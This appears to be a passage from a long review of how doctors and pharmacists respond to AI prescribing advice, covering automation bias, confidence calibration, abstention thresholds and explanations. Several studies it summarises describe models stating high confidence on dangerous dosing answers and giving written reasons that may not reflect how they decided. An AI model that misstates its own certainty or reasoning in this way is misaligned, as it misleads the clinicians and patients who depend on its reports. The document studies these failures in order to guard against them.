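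Even when a doctor gives the AI's advice little weight, the dose can change dangerously. If a doctor plans a vasopressor dose of 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute and the AI recommends 0.50, a weight of 0.25 on the advice doubles the dose to 0.20. If the AI recommends 0.14, the same weight raises the dose only to 0.11. This may have happened in the experiment, where the weight did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice, but vasopressor doses moved by an average of 0.08 after unsafe advice and only 0.01 after safe advice. Fluid doses, however, moved less after unsafe advice. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice also tended to ask for a second opinion, which would have reduced the danger.

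The measure suits continuous doses better than the choices in most prescriptions. A doctor choosing between 15 mg and 20 mg of rivaroxaban can't pick a dose in between, so each doctor's weight is either 0 or 1, and an average of 0.5 means that half of them switched. When the doctor's first choice matches the advice, the formula divides by zero. The measure also requires the dose the doctor chose before seeing the advice, which a system that prefills doses never records.

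### Improving on poor advice

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues found a more encouraging response in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (October 2026). They gave 228 US critical care doctors four to six difficult sepsis cases each, with AI advice on all but one. Five specialists had already rated the possible treatments for every case. The advice came from a working model whose decisions had looked better than the original clinicians' across 6,928 past patients, but not in several kinds of complex case.

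The researchers randomly assigned each doctor to one of three formats. The table shows how often doctors chose a top-rated treatment and how often they would have chosen one if they had always followed the advice.

| Advice shown | Doctors' actual choices | If they had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
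| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw a single recommendation did far better than the recommendation itself, but not significantly better than doctors without advice. The study therefore doesn't show that the AI improved care, though it does show that poor advice doesn't always make experienced doctors worse.

Sivaraman and colleagues attribute this to "advice adaptation", in which a doctor starts from the AI's plan and changes part of it. The treatments formed a grid, with fluid options along one side and vasopressor options along the other. When the single recommendation was poor, doctors chose a plan one step away from it on the grid 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% for doctors without advice. When it was good, they did so less often than doctors without advice (21.3% compared with 48.7%). Many kept the AI's fluid plan and changed the vasopressors. A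 few said the advice made them think harder, and one described feeling "like someone else was watching over me judging my decision".

The same doctors also showed signs of over-reliance. They chose the AI's exact plan 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for doctors without advice. This increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor.

Adapting the poor advice worked partly because it was often only one step away from a top-rated treatment. In prescribing checks, a small adjustment often can't fix the error, for example when the patient should not take the drug at all. And when the software raises no alert, as with the dangerous drugs that Lyell's students missed, the doctor has no advice to reconsider.

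### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether doctors would correct a faulty AI after watching it fail, in two online experiments with 105 and 118 doctors. Each doctor saw 60 fictional patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

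The labels were meaningless because the drug's effectiveness was the same in both groups. Afterwards the doctors rated its effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| "High sensitivity" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
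| "Low sensitivity" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Effectiveness rating, "high sensitivity" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "low sensitivity" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In the first experiment, the false label kept a useful drug from many patients. In the second, doctors gave a useless drug to most of the "high sensitivity" group and believed it worked.

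The labels also limited what the doctors could learn. In the first experiment, the doctors left only about 3 of the 30 "high sensitivity" patients untreated, too few for a useful comparison. But a lack of evidence can't fully explain their ratings of the drug. In the second experiment, they left about 19 "low sensitivity" patients untreated and saw around 13 of them recover, the same rate as with the drug, yet they still gave it a rating of 47.

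The doctors knew nothing else about the disease, and nobody told them whether the AI was experimental, so it was reasonable to trust the labels at first. Vinas and colleagues accept that some deference may have been sensible, but argue that the ratings should have reflected the recoveries.

Real prescribers know more about their patients, but they get much worse feedback. They rarely see 60 outcomes in a row, and most mistaken anticoagulant doses do no visible harm, so a doctor is unlikely to discover from outcomes that the software uses the wrong kidney formula.

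### Rejecting good advice

Clinicians can also trust software too little, which researchers call under-reliance. Lyell's students overrode correct alerts in 8.3% of cases, often because the patient already took the drug or had a condition that it treats. Those reasons can explain why a drug is wanted, but they don't show that it is safe. Under-reliance is harder to measure on real wards because many of the doctors' overrides there are justified, as the override studies showed.

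*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) found that access to a model, now several generations old, did not significantly improve the diagnostic reasoning of 50 doctors, even though the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors who worked without it. The doctors may have dismissed good answers, or they may not have known how to question the model well. The later trial by Everett and colleagues supports the idea that presentation matters, since doctors improved when a customised system set out its analysis for them.

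Some clinicians reject AI prescribing altogether. In *The Clinician's Veto* (2026), a survey about autonomous prescribing, one respondent wrote that "AI agents have NO ROLE in medicine". Others feared that drug companies or politicians would influence the recommendations. A clinician who dismissed every recommendation for such reasons would avoid the errors that come from following wrong advice, but would gain nothing from correct warnings.

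A single visible mistake can also damage trust. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (Tsai, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which people lost confidence in an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it still outperformed humans. A pharmacist who remembers one absurd alert may therefore discount a later correct one.

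### Experience, workload and rare errors

Experience partly protects clinicians against wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%.

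In the intensive care experiment, junior and senior doctors did not differ clearly in how often they stopped unsafe advice. Juniors asked for a second opinion in 70% of trials, compared with 28% for seniors, so a hospital may be able to offset inexperience by making senior help easy to reach. Juniors may also be easier to persuade. When the nurse gave a scripted defence of an unsafe recommendation, two of the 38 doctors, both junior, changed their minds and accepted it. These studies offer little evidence on whether experienced doctors reject more good advice.

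The evidence on workload is less consistent. Interruptions and longer drug lists did not increase automation bias among Lyell's students, but the half-finished order stayed on screen during an interruption, and the longer cases were little harder than the short ones. In another analysis of the experiment, students who missed problems were under less mental strain than those who caught them, which suggests that some had stopped checking rather than become overwhelmed.

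Time pressure may matter more than difficulty. The pathologists in the study by Rosbach and colleagues gave AI advice more weight when short of time. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI agents, participants said they checked less when they were rushed or thought the stakes were low. In prescribing, haste could lead clinicians to rely too much on prefilled doses and too little on alerts, because clicking through accepts the dose but overrides the alert.

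Rare errors are even harder to catch. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises research on vigilance, which found that people detect a signal less reliably as it becomes rarer and as they watch for longer. Experiments seldom reproduce these conditions, because researchers need enough errors to analyse. The advice was wrong in half of the supported cases in the student experiment and in a third of the intensive care trials.

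In Tsai and colleagues' experiment, thirty US pharmacists compared photographs of filled medicine bottles with reference images, with and without help from an AI. The AI was normally right 98.46% of the time, but the researchers added errors to bring that down to 79%. The pharmacists looked at the photographs for longer when the advice was wrong. This is encouraging, but the AI was wrong about roughly one bottle in 5 instead of the usual one in 65, so the pharmacists had far more reason to stay alert than they normally would.

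In everyday use, the rarity of flawed orders can lead pharmacists to rely too little on software's warnings and too much on its approvals. Most of the orders that the Mayo Clinic rules flagged were sound, as were nearly all of those they passed. Pharmacists using such software would soon learn that most orders are sound whether or not they are flagged, which would make them more likely to let a flawed order through.

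### Is a signature a reliable safeguard?

When AI helps write or check an order, the usual reassurance is that a human signs it. *From authoring to editing*, an article about AI-written medical notes, points out that this works only if the reviewer can find the error and actually does the review. A signature doesn't show that either condition was met.

The student experiment gives a rough idea of how much a signature could add. Suppose software flags 80 of 100 flawed prescriptions, and the people who sign them behave like Lyell's students. They would act on about 73 of the 80 correct alerts, override the other 7, and catch about 4 of the 20 problems that the software missed. The total, about 78, is much better than the 51 they would catch without software, but slightly below the 80 that the software flagged. If they acted on every correct alert and checked the other prescriptions as carefully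 as they did without software, the total would be about 90.

Qualified doctors also approve flawed work, though they should do better than students. In a 2025 simulation, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. On average they missed two thirds of the flawed drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*. Another summary of the study, by epocrates, reports that doctors sent 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts without edits, and that 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

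Human review can work well when errors are visible on the page. *For the record*, a review of speech software in healthcare, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The paper adds that omissions are harder to spot because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. A reviewer may see at once that a transcribed dose makes no sense, but nothing on the screen shows that an interaction alert is missing.

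Training has not solved the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial from summer 2025, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could consult answers from GPT-4o, an older model, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Planting errors in three of the six answers offered to one group lowered its scores by 14 percentage points compared with the group whose answers had no planted errors. If the scores covered all six cases equally and the three sound answers had the same effect in both groups, the loss on the cases with flawed answers was about 28 points.

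Prompts shown with each case may help more. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* is a 2026 trial in which 72 doctors with AI training used the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three of six cases. Doctors who saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating for each answer scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the answers alone (95% CI 1.4 to 13.9). Three other language models produced the ratings, so the doctors were partly relying on other AI to decide when to doubt ChatGPT.

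## Whether confidence scores improve the decision

Software can attach a confidence score to each verdict, such as a 90% probability that a dose is right. A clinician could then check low-confidence advice more carefully, and a hospital could send only those cases to a second reviewer. Both uses depend on how accurate the score is and how clinicians respond to it.

### What a stated 90% should mean

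Confidence is calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the software is right. Suppose two systems each check 40 prescriptions, and a panel later decides which verdicts were right. The table groups each system's verdicts by stated confidence, with ten in each group.

| Stated confidence | Calibrated system: right out of 10 | Overconfident system: right out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 5 |
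| 70% | 7 | 6 |
| 80% | 8 | 6 |
| 90% | 9 | 7 |

A pharmacist who relied on the second system's 90% confidence scores would expect one error in ten verdicts and get three. But ten cases are too few to judge real software, because a perfectly calibrated system would get seven or fewer right about 7% of the time. If only 70 of 100 verdicts at 90% confidence were correct, that would be very strong evidence of overconfidence.

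Researchers often summarise these gaps as the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = sum over all groups of (verdicts in group ÷ all verdicts) × |share right − average stated confidence|

The overconfident system's gaps are 10, 10, 20 and 20 percentage points, so its ECE is 0.15. ECE depends partly on how researchers draw the groups, so *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) ranks models by the Brier score, which needs no groups. The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability of being right and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer adds 0.81 to the sum at 90% confidence and 0.36 at 60%, so confident mistakes raise the score most.

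A calibrated score can still be useless. In the Mayo Clinic study, 98% of orders were sound, so software that gave every order a 98% chance of being sound would have been perfectly calibrated, but it would not have helped the pharmacist find the other 2%. A useful score also has to be lower when the software is wrong than when it is right, a property called discrimination. Conversely, the survey *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Diagnosis in the Internet of Medical Things* warns that a model can rank patients well and still be dangerous if an overconfident probability leads to false reassurance.

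### Where the number comes from

A classifier, such as a model trained on past prescriptions, first computes a raw score z, which can be any number. A standard formula turns it into a probability: p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)). A raw score of 0 gives 50%, and 2.2 gives 90%.

If the probabilities are too extreme, developers can correct them with temperature scaling. They use cases with known answers to find the number T for which p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z/T)) best fits the results. *R-GCRED*, a paper on depression screening, uses this method and gives the example of a stated 90% that is right only 70% of the time. A T of about 2.6 would turn that 90% into 70%.

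Dividing every raw score by the same T doesn't change their order, so temperature scaling can correct a misleading 90% but can't make the classifier better at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) found a similar limit with two language models that were strongly overconfident on exam-style questions. A single T removed most of their calibration error, but withholding the least confident answers helped substantially only for the most accurate model.

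The simplest way to get a confidence score from a language model is to ask for one along with its answer. This works with any commercial model, but the score is generated as text, like the answer itself. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models' internal activity contained a well-calibrated signal of whether an answer was right, but that the stated confidence was almost unrelated to it. Steering the stated number towards the internal signal improved calibration, but this requires access to the model's internals.

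Another method uses the probability that the model assigned to its chosen answer as it generated the text. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, this gave better Brier scores than stated confidence for every model on 2,487 US medical exam questions, though GPT-4o's scores differed only slightly (0.09 compared with 0.10). Researchers can also ask the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree, but this takes more computation and fails when the model repeats the same mistake.

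### Exam questions and medication tasks

The best recent models are fairly well calibrated on medical exam questions. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from 20 medical specialties in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE), 0.060, and GPT-4o had the highest, 0.127. Accuracy was a poor guide to calibration, since Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but had the second-highest ECE. ECE also varied by subject, from 0.041 for skin disease to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, so an average over all of medicine is weak evidence of how well calibrated a model is on prescribing.

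ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested some newer models on 200 non-medical questions, including arithmetic and facts that the models could not know. The two best, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had Brier scores of 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). But five of the 15 models did worse than random guessing with an honest confidence of 25%. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer ones, so a hospital can't assume that an update improves calibration.

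Results on dosing questions are much worse. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, gave eight models 230 consumer questions about acetaminophen (paracetamol) and ibuprofen. The correct answer was that the dose was allowed, that it broke a labelled limit, or that key information was missing. The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 10. Their ECE ranged from 0.234 to 0.405, and their confidence was almost as high when they were wrong:

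| Model | Final answers correct | Average confidence when right | Average confidence when wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 88% | 86% | 0.332 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 87% | 78% | 0.234 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 92% | 86% | 0.346 |

GPT-4o-mini correctly rejected a single 1,500 mg dose of paracetamol with a confidence of 9 out of 10. It then approved 2,000 mg twice a day with the same confidence, because it checked the daily total but not the limit for a single dose. A user who saw only the two scores could not have told which answer was dangerous.

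The other ways of measuring confidence did no better. Kousar and colleagues could read the answer probabilities of five models, and in all five these were worse calibrated than the stated scores, the opposite of the result on exam questions. The comparison is imperfect because the models gave a bare letter in one test and a short explanation in the other. Agreement between repeated answers was misleading too. GPT-5.6-terra gave its most common answer in 93.6% of runs, but that answer was right for only 54.8% of questions.

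These figures overstate the danger in one respect. GPT-5.6-terra approved only 17 of the 114 prohibited doses. In most of its other errors on those questions, it answered that information was missing, which would prompt a review in joint approval. The researchers also ran the two newer GPT models without their reasoning mode, which may have lowered their accuracy. The questions came from consumers, so they don't show how models perform on hospital orders with full records.

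*Identifying Deprescribing Opportunities With Large Language Models in Older Adults* (Socrates, Wright and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o on real records, asking it which of 626 medicines taken by 92 emergency patients at Yale should be stopped. Only 47% of its recommendations to stop a drug were correct. The researchers then let the model pass its least confident cases to a human. When they measured confidence by the model's own stated confidence, its F1 score on the remaining cases ranged from 0.58 to 0.69, depending on how many it passed on. When they used agreement across five repeated answers, weighted by stated confidence, the range was 0.62 to 0.73.

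The researchers call this a marginal improvement and blame poor calibration, noting that confidence never fell below about 54% even when the model was wrong. That minimum is weak evidence, because the winning side of a two-way vote always has at least half the weight. The small benefit from passing on cases is stronger evidence, because it suggests that many of the wrong recommendations came with high confidence.

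### Two reasons for the same 60%

A confidence score of 60% can mean that the model has seen few similar patients (epistemic uncertainty) or that the evidence supports more than one answer (aleatoric uncertainty). *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) explains that more data or a better model can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but even unlimited data would not remove aleatoric uncertainty.

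If a model was trained on few patients who weigh under 40 kg, the uncertainty behind a 60% score for such a patient is mainly epistemic. The hospital should send the case to someone with relevant experience, and the developer should collect more examples. By contrast, the label allows the 82-year-old woman on rivaroxaban to take erythromycin if the benefit justifies the risk, so a model trained on a million similar patients could still correctly split its probability between approving and stopping the order. In that case the prescriber needs to see the options and the reasons for each.

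Developers can partly distinguish two sources of uncertainty by running several versions of a model on the same case. If every version gives 60%, the evidence itself is probably balanced. If half give 95% and half give 25%, the average is also 60%, but the versions differ because the data did not settle the question. A display that shows only the average hides this difference. *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care* (2026) describes a related method for choosing epilepsy drugs, which combines the drug probabilities from successive versions of a prompt and passes the case to a clinician when the combined probabilities are not concentrated on one drug.

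A small gap between two drugs' predicted chances of success isn't always a reason for concern. *Machine learning-driven decision support for antibiotic optimization in typhoid fever* describes a classifier that estimates each antibiotic's chance of success. It marked 173 of 415 patients as ambiguous because even the best drug had a predicted chance below 50%. The researchers also measured the gap between the top two drugs. When both have a 95% chance of working, the doctor can safely choose either, even though the gap is zero. The gap is also zero when both have a 30% chance, but then the doctor needs a different plan.

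Missing information about the patient is a separate and often easier problem. More training data won't reveal the woman's height or current creatinine, but a nurse can measure her height and a laboratory can test her creatinine. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) therefore separates asking for more patient information from passing the case to a clinician. Research on models that only abstain usually doesn't make this distinction. Telling a prescriber that the creatinine result is five weeks old is more useful than reporting 60% confidence, because the prescriber then knows to order a new test.

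### Pharmacists who saw the AI's confidence

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, 2025) reports the main results of the Michigan pill-photograph trial, whose reading times appeared in the previous section. The pharmacists matched images of pills and did not judge doses, interactions or kidney function.

The 30 pharmacists each checked 100 bottles without AI and 100 with it, in random order. Half of the pharmacists saw the AI's verdict on the pill's imprint, colour, shape and score line. The other half also saw a chart of the AI's confidence, based on 50 slightly different predictions for each image. The researchers had lowered the AI's accuracy to 79% for the test.

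| Situation | Bottles per pharmacist with AI | Correct without AI | Correct with AI, no confidence | Correct with AI and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bottles | 100 | 91.3% | 94.2% | 93.1% |
| AI rightly rejected a wrong drug | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| AI rightly accepted the right drug | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| AI wrongly accepted a wrong drug | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
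| AI wrongly rejected the right drug | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

(The figures without AI come from a different set of bottles and depend only on whether the bottle held the right drug.)

Pharmacists did slightly better overall without the confidence chart. Lester still concludes that showing confidence protects patients, partly because pharmacists who saw the chart caught more of the wrong drugs that the AI had accepted (83.3% versus 76.7%). But each group had 15 pharmacists who each saw only two such bottles, so the difference is between 25 and 23 of 30 decisions and could easily be chance.

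The 22 bottles with a correct warning provide better evidence of a benefit, although there were still only 15 pharmacists in each group. But pharmacists who saw the chart also rejected 5.9% of the correctly filled bottles that the AI had accepted, compared with 0.8% without it (row below). That difference matters more in a real pharmacy, where most bottles are correct. Suppose 1.5% of 10,000 bottles contained the wrong drug, the AI was always right and pharmacists behaved as they did in the trial. With the chart, they would catch about 6 more wrong bottles and reject about 500 more correct ones, or roughly 80 for each extra wrong bottle caught.

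Lester suggests that the chart made pharmacists more cautious by reminding them that the AI could be wrong. This fits three of the four situations, but it doesn't explain why they rejected fewer correct bottles when the AI wrongly told them to, unless the chart also showed that those warnings were doubtful. Pharmacists who saw the chart were 0.3 to 1.9 seconds faster in each situation than those who saw the AI's verdict alone, which is odd if they were being more careful. The pharmacists who saw the chart were also about seven years younger on average, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

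Evidence from other tasks is limited and mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found only two studies that showed clinicians the AI's certainty. In one, diagnostic performance improved overall but fell when the AI was highly certain, perhaps because clinicians stopped checking. The doctors who did better with traffic-light ratings for ChatGPT-5.1 also saw the model's general accuracy, so the ratings may not account for all of the improvement.

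Outside medicine, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) summarises a study by Zhang and colleagues in which confidence scores did not improve decisions. The cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people, so they had little to add when its confidence was low. The paper also describes a study in which cautious wording made people accept fewer answers but did not improve their accuracy, because they became more sceptical of right and wrong answers alike.

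*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues, 2025) reports an override rate of 99.3% for low-confidence diagnoses and 1.7% for high-confidence ones. A formula, not clinicians, decided which diagnoses to override, and the confidence score was one of its main inputs. The rates therefore reflect how the formula works and don't show how doctors respond to confidence scores.

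### Setting a threshold from costs

Instead of showing every score, a hospital can set a confidence threshold below which the AI abstains, withholding its recommendation and leaving the decision to the clinician. The hospital can use the same calculation to set the threshold when software approves some prescriptions alone and sends the rest for review.

Let p be the probability that a prescription is flawed, M the cost of a missed problem and R the cost of a review. If the software approves the prescription alone, the expected cost is p × M. If a clinician reviews it and never makes a mistake, the cost is R. Review is the better choice when p × M is greater than R, so the threshold is:

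p > R ÷ M

If missing an anticoagulant overdose is 100 times as bad as having to review an order, a clinician should see every order with more than a 1% chance of being flawed. The software would have to be at least 99% sure before approving an order alone. If missing a duplicate laxative is only ten times as bad as a review, a clinician should see orders with more than a 10% chance of being flawed.

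Clinicians make mistakes too. Let s be the share of flawed prescriptions that the clinician catches, f the share of sound ones that the clinician wrongly stops, and F the cost of a false stop. Review now costs R + p(1 − s)M + (1 − p)fF, and the threshold becomes:

p > (R + fF) ÷ (sM + fF)

The clinician in the earlier example catches 70% of flawed prescriptions and wrongly stops 5% of sound ones. If a false stop counts as much as four reviews and a missed problem still counts as much as 100, the threshold rises from 1% to about 1.7%. The threshold is higher for a less reliable reviewer because each review prevents less harm.

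The formula's inputs are hard to get. The costs are value judgements, and p has to be calibrated at the extreme end of the scale. If orders with a stated 99% chance of being sound were sound only 95% of the time, five flawed orders in every 100 would go through instead of one. A confidence rating from 1 to 10 is too coarse for this. To be reasonably sure that fewer than 1% of approved orders are flawed, a hospital would have to audit about 300 of them and find no errors.

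Good overall calibration can also hide a group of patients for whom the software is often wrong. Suppose software gives 1,000 verdicts at 95% confidence and is right for 97% of 900 ordinary patients but only 77% of 100 patients with a rare kidney disorder. It is right 950 times, so it looks perfectly calibrated, yet almost a quarter of the verdicts for the rare group are wrong and none of them triggers a review. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites recent research that found abstention harmed patients with under-represented conditions even though the overall calibration error looked small.

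Language models do not reliably abstain when simply given the option. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-14B abstained on 22% of medical questions when the prompt contained no worked examples. With a few examples, it abstained on only 1.3%, although it was right on 62%. It therefore gave wrong answers to nearly all the questions it could not answer correctly, instead of abstaining. A hospital that changes the prompt would have to test the abstention rate again.

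The hospital should also report coverage, the share of prescriptions that the software decides. Software that decides only the easiest tenth could be very accurate and still save pharmacists little work.

### What clinicians do when the AI abstains

Threshold calculations usually assume that clinicians perform as well when the AI withholds its prediction as they do when working without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested that assumption with 259 US hospital clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025). Each clinician treated nine written cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient could have any combination of them. Each cause had its own treatment, so every case required three decisions.

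The clinicians treated the first three cases without the AI. For the other six cases, 125 clinicians saw all the AI's predictions. The other 134 saw the same predictions except the ones likely to mislead them, which the software replaced with the message "the model defers to you". This second group first had to confirm they understood that the message meant the AI was giving no prediction either way.

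The table covers only the decisions for which the AI's prediction was usually wrong.

| | Clinician alone | Wrong AI prediction shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments that clinicians missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments that clinicians gave | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Abstention brought unneeded treatment back to its original level, but clinicians missed needed treatments as often as when they saw wrong predictions. The rise in missed treatments, from 31% to 42%, was statistically significant, but the remaining loss of accuracy, from 62% to 55%, was not. The researchers compared each AI group only with clinicians working alone, so it is less certain that abstention was better than showing the wrong predictions.

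Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the missing prediction to mean that the disease was absent, despite the instructions. The predictions that remained on the screen may also have drawn attention to the other diseases. Among clinicians who had used decision support before, the rate of missed treatments was 2 percentage points higher when the AI abstained than when they worked alone, compared with 13 points higher among those who hadn't. Training may therefore help, but the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to compare the groups reliably.

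The abstention in this study was far better than a real system could manage, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. Only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. A real system would have to rely on its confidence scores, so it would show some wrong predictions and hide more correct ones. However, every clinician treated the cases without AI first, so tiredness could explain part of the later decline.

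A hospital using the threshold formula should therefore measure s, the share of flawed prescriptions that clinicians catch, while the abstention message is on the screen. If pharmacists reacted like these clinicians, s would fall from 69% to 58%. But the direction of the effect in prescribing is unknown. A pharmacist who sees "no recommendation" might think the software found no problem and approve a dangerous order, or might take the message as a warning and stop a sound one.

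### When a score could help a prescriber

A confidence score is most useful when it is low in the cases the AI gets wrong and the clinician can find out something the AI doesn't know. For the woman on rivaroxaban, software might give a low score because her estimated kidney function is close to the dosing threshold and her blood test is old. The prescriber can order a new test, which could settle the question. If the score is low because the label leaves the decision to clinical judgement, the prescriber can at least explain why the patient needs erythromycin.

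A confidence score misleads when it measures certainty about the wrong question. Software that uses the patient's reported eGFR of 53 could report 99% confidence in the 20 mg dose because 53 is above the cutoff of 50. That score would leave out the main uncertainty, which is whether to use the eGFR formula at all. A high score might also discourage the prescriber from calculating the patient's creatinine clearance, the one check that would reveal the conflict with the label.

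The trials with clinicians described here used pill photographs, breathing problems and diagnostic cases. None compared prescribers' judgments of doses or interactions with and without a confidence score, and none reproduced a normal workload in which about 98% of orders are sound. They also did not test whether a stated reason for abstaining, such as an old creatinine result, leads to fewer missed problems than a percentage or a bare "no recommendation".

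## Whether explanations improve the decision

A confidence score indicates how far a prescriber should trust the AI's advice, and an explanation gives the reasons for that advice. Explanations can improve decisions by helping clinicians accept more correct advice or reject more incorrect advice. An explanation that makes all advice more convincing helps when the AI is right but does harm when it is wrong.

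### Five kinds of explanation

A prescriber needs to be able to check an explanation against the patient's record or a reference. The explanation should also reflect how the software produced its result. The common kinds of explanation differ on both points.

| Explanation | What a prescriber can check | Whether it reflects how the software reached its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The rule and its source | The patient's figures, the calculation and the source | Yes, because the rule produced the verdict |
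| The inputs that weighed most | Whether the inputs are correct, but not whether they deserved that weight | Often only approximately |
| Similar past cases | Whether those patients resemble this one, if the software shows their details | Yes, if the software decides by comparing cases |
| Predicted outcomes of the alternatives | Very little without data on other patients | Yes, if the software picks the option with the best prediction |
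| A language model's written reasons | The facts and sources in the text | Not necessarily |

A list of inputs such as "age, creatinine, rivaroxaban" shows a prescriber what to check, but not whether the dose is too high or too low.

An explanation can also accurately describe how software reached a recommendation and still be weak evidence for it. The sepsis model that Sivaraman and colleagues tested finds the 100 most similar moments in past patients' care, groups them by treatment, and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. Showing those death rates would explain the recommendation exactly. But the model compares 12 treatments, so an even split would leave about eight cases for each. One more death would then raise a treatment's rate by about 12 percentage points. Doctors also give some treatments mainly to sicker patients, which makes those treatments look worse than they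 are.

A language model generates its reasons as text, so they can sound sensible without reflecting how it reached its verdict. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research to warn that such an explanation may omit the findings that led to the decision.

### Two explanations for the rivaroxaban dose

Software that recommends 15 mg of rivaroxaban for the 82-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation might give this explanation: "Creatinine clearance is 38 mL/min by Cockcroft-Gault (age 82, actual weight 58 kg, creatinine 1.05 mg/dL). For atrial fibrillation, the US label sets 15 mg once a day at 50 mL/min or below." The prescriber can repeat the calculation and look up the label. They can also dispute the advice if, for example, the weight is out of date or the patient takes the drug for a clot in her leg.

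A language model that recommends 20 mg could write: "Her kidney function is 53, above the label's cutoff of 50. At 82 she has a substantial risk of stroke, and too low a dose could leave her unprotected." A prescriber who checks each statement will find that the laboratory reported 53, the label has a cutoff of 50, and too low a dose could fail to prevent a stroke. But the explanation compares an eGFR with a cutoff for creatinine clearance, a mistake that is easy to miss because the text doesn't name either measure. A link to the label would make the explanation look more reliable without correcting the mistake.

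The first explanation is better, but it shows only that the software followed the label, not whether the label's formula is the best one for her. Explanations also usually come with alerts, so software that relied on the 53 would approve her current 20 mg without giving a reason. To expose that error, the software would have to show its calculation for approved orders too.

### Dosing experiments in intensive care

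*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations change the doses doctors prescribe. In the study, 86 intensive care doctors each prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for 16 written sepsis cases. Each doctor saw different patients under four conditions: no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's recommended doses, and the AI's doses with a list of the inputs that most influenced them. The table shows how much each kind of advice changed the average dose compared with no advice.

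| Information shown | Change in fluid dose | Change in vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 mL/h | 0.04 micrograms/kg/min |
| AI's doses | 90 mL/h | 0.05 micrograms/kg/min |
| AI's doses with an explanation | 85 mL/h | 0.05 micrograms/kg/min |

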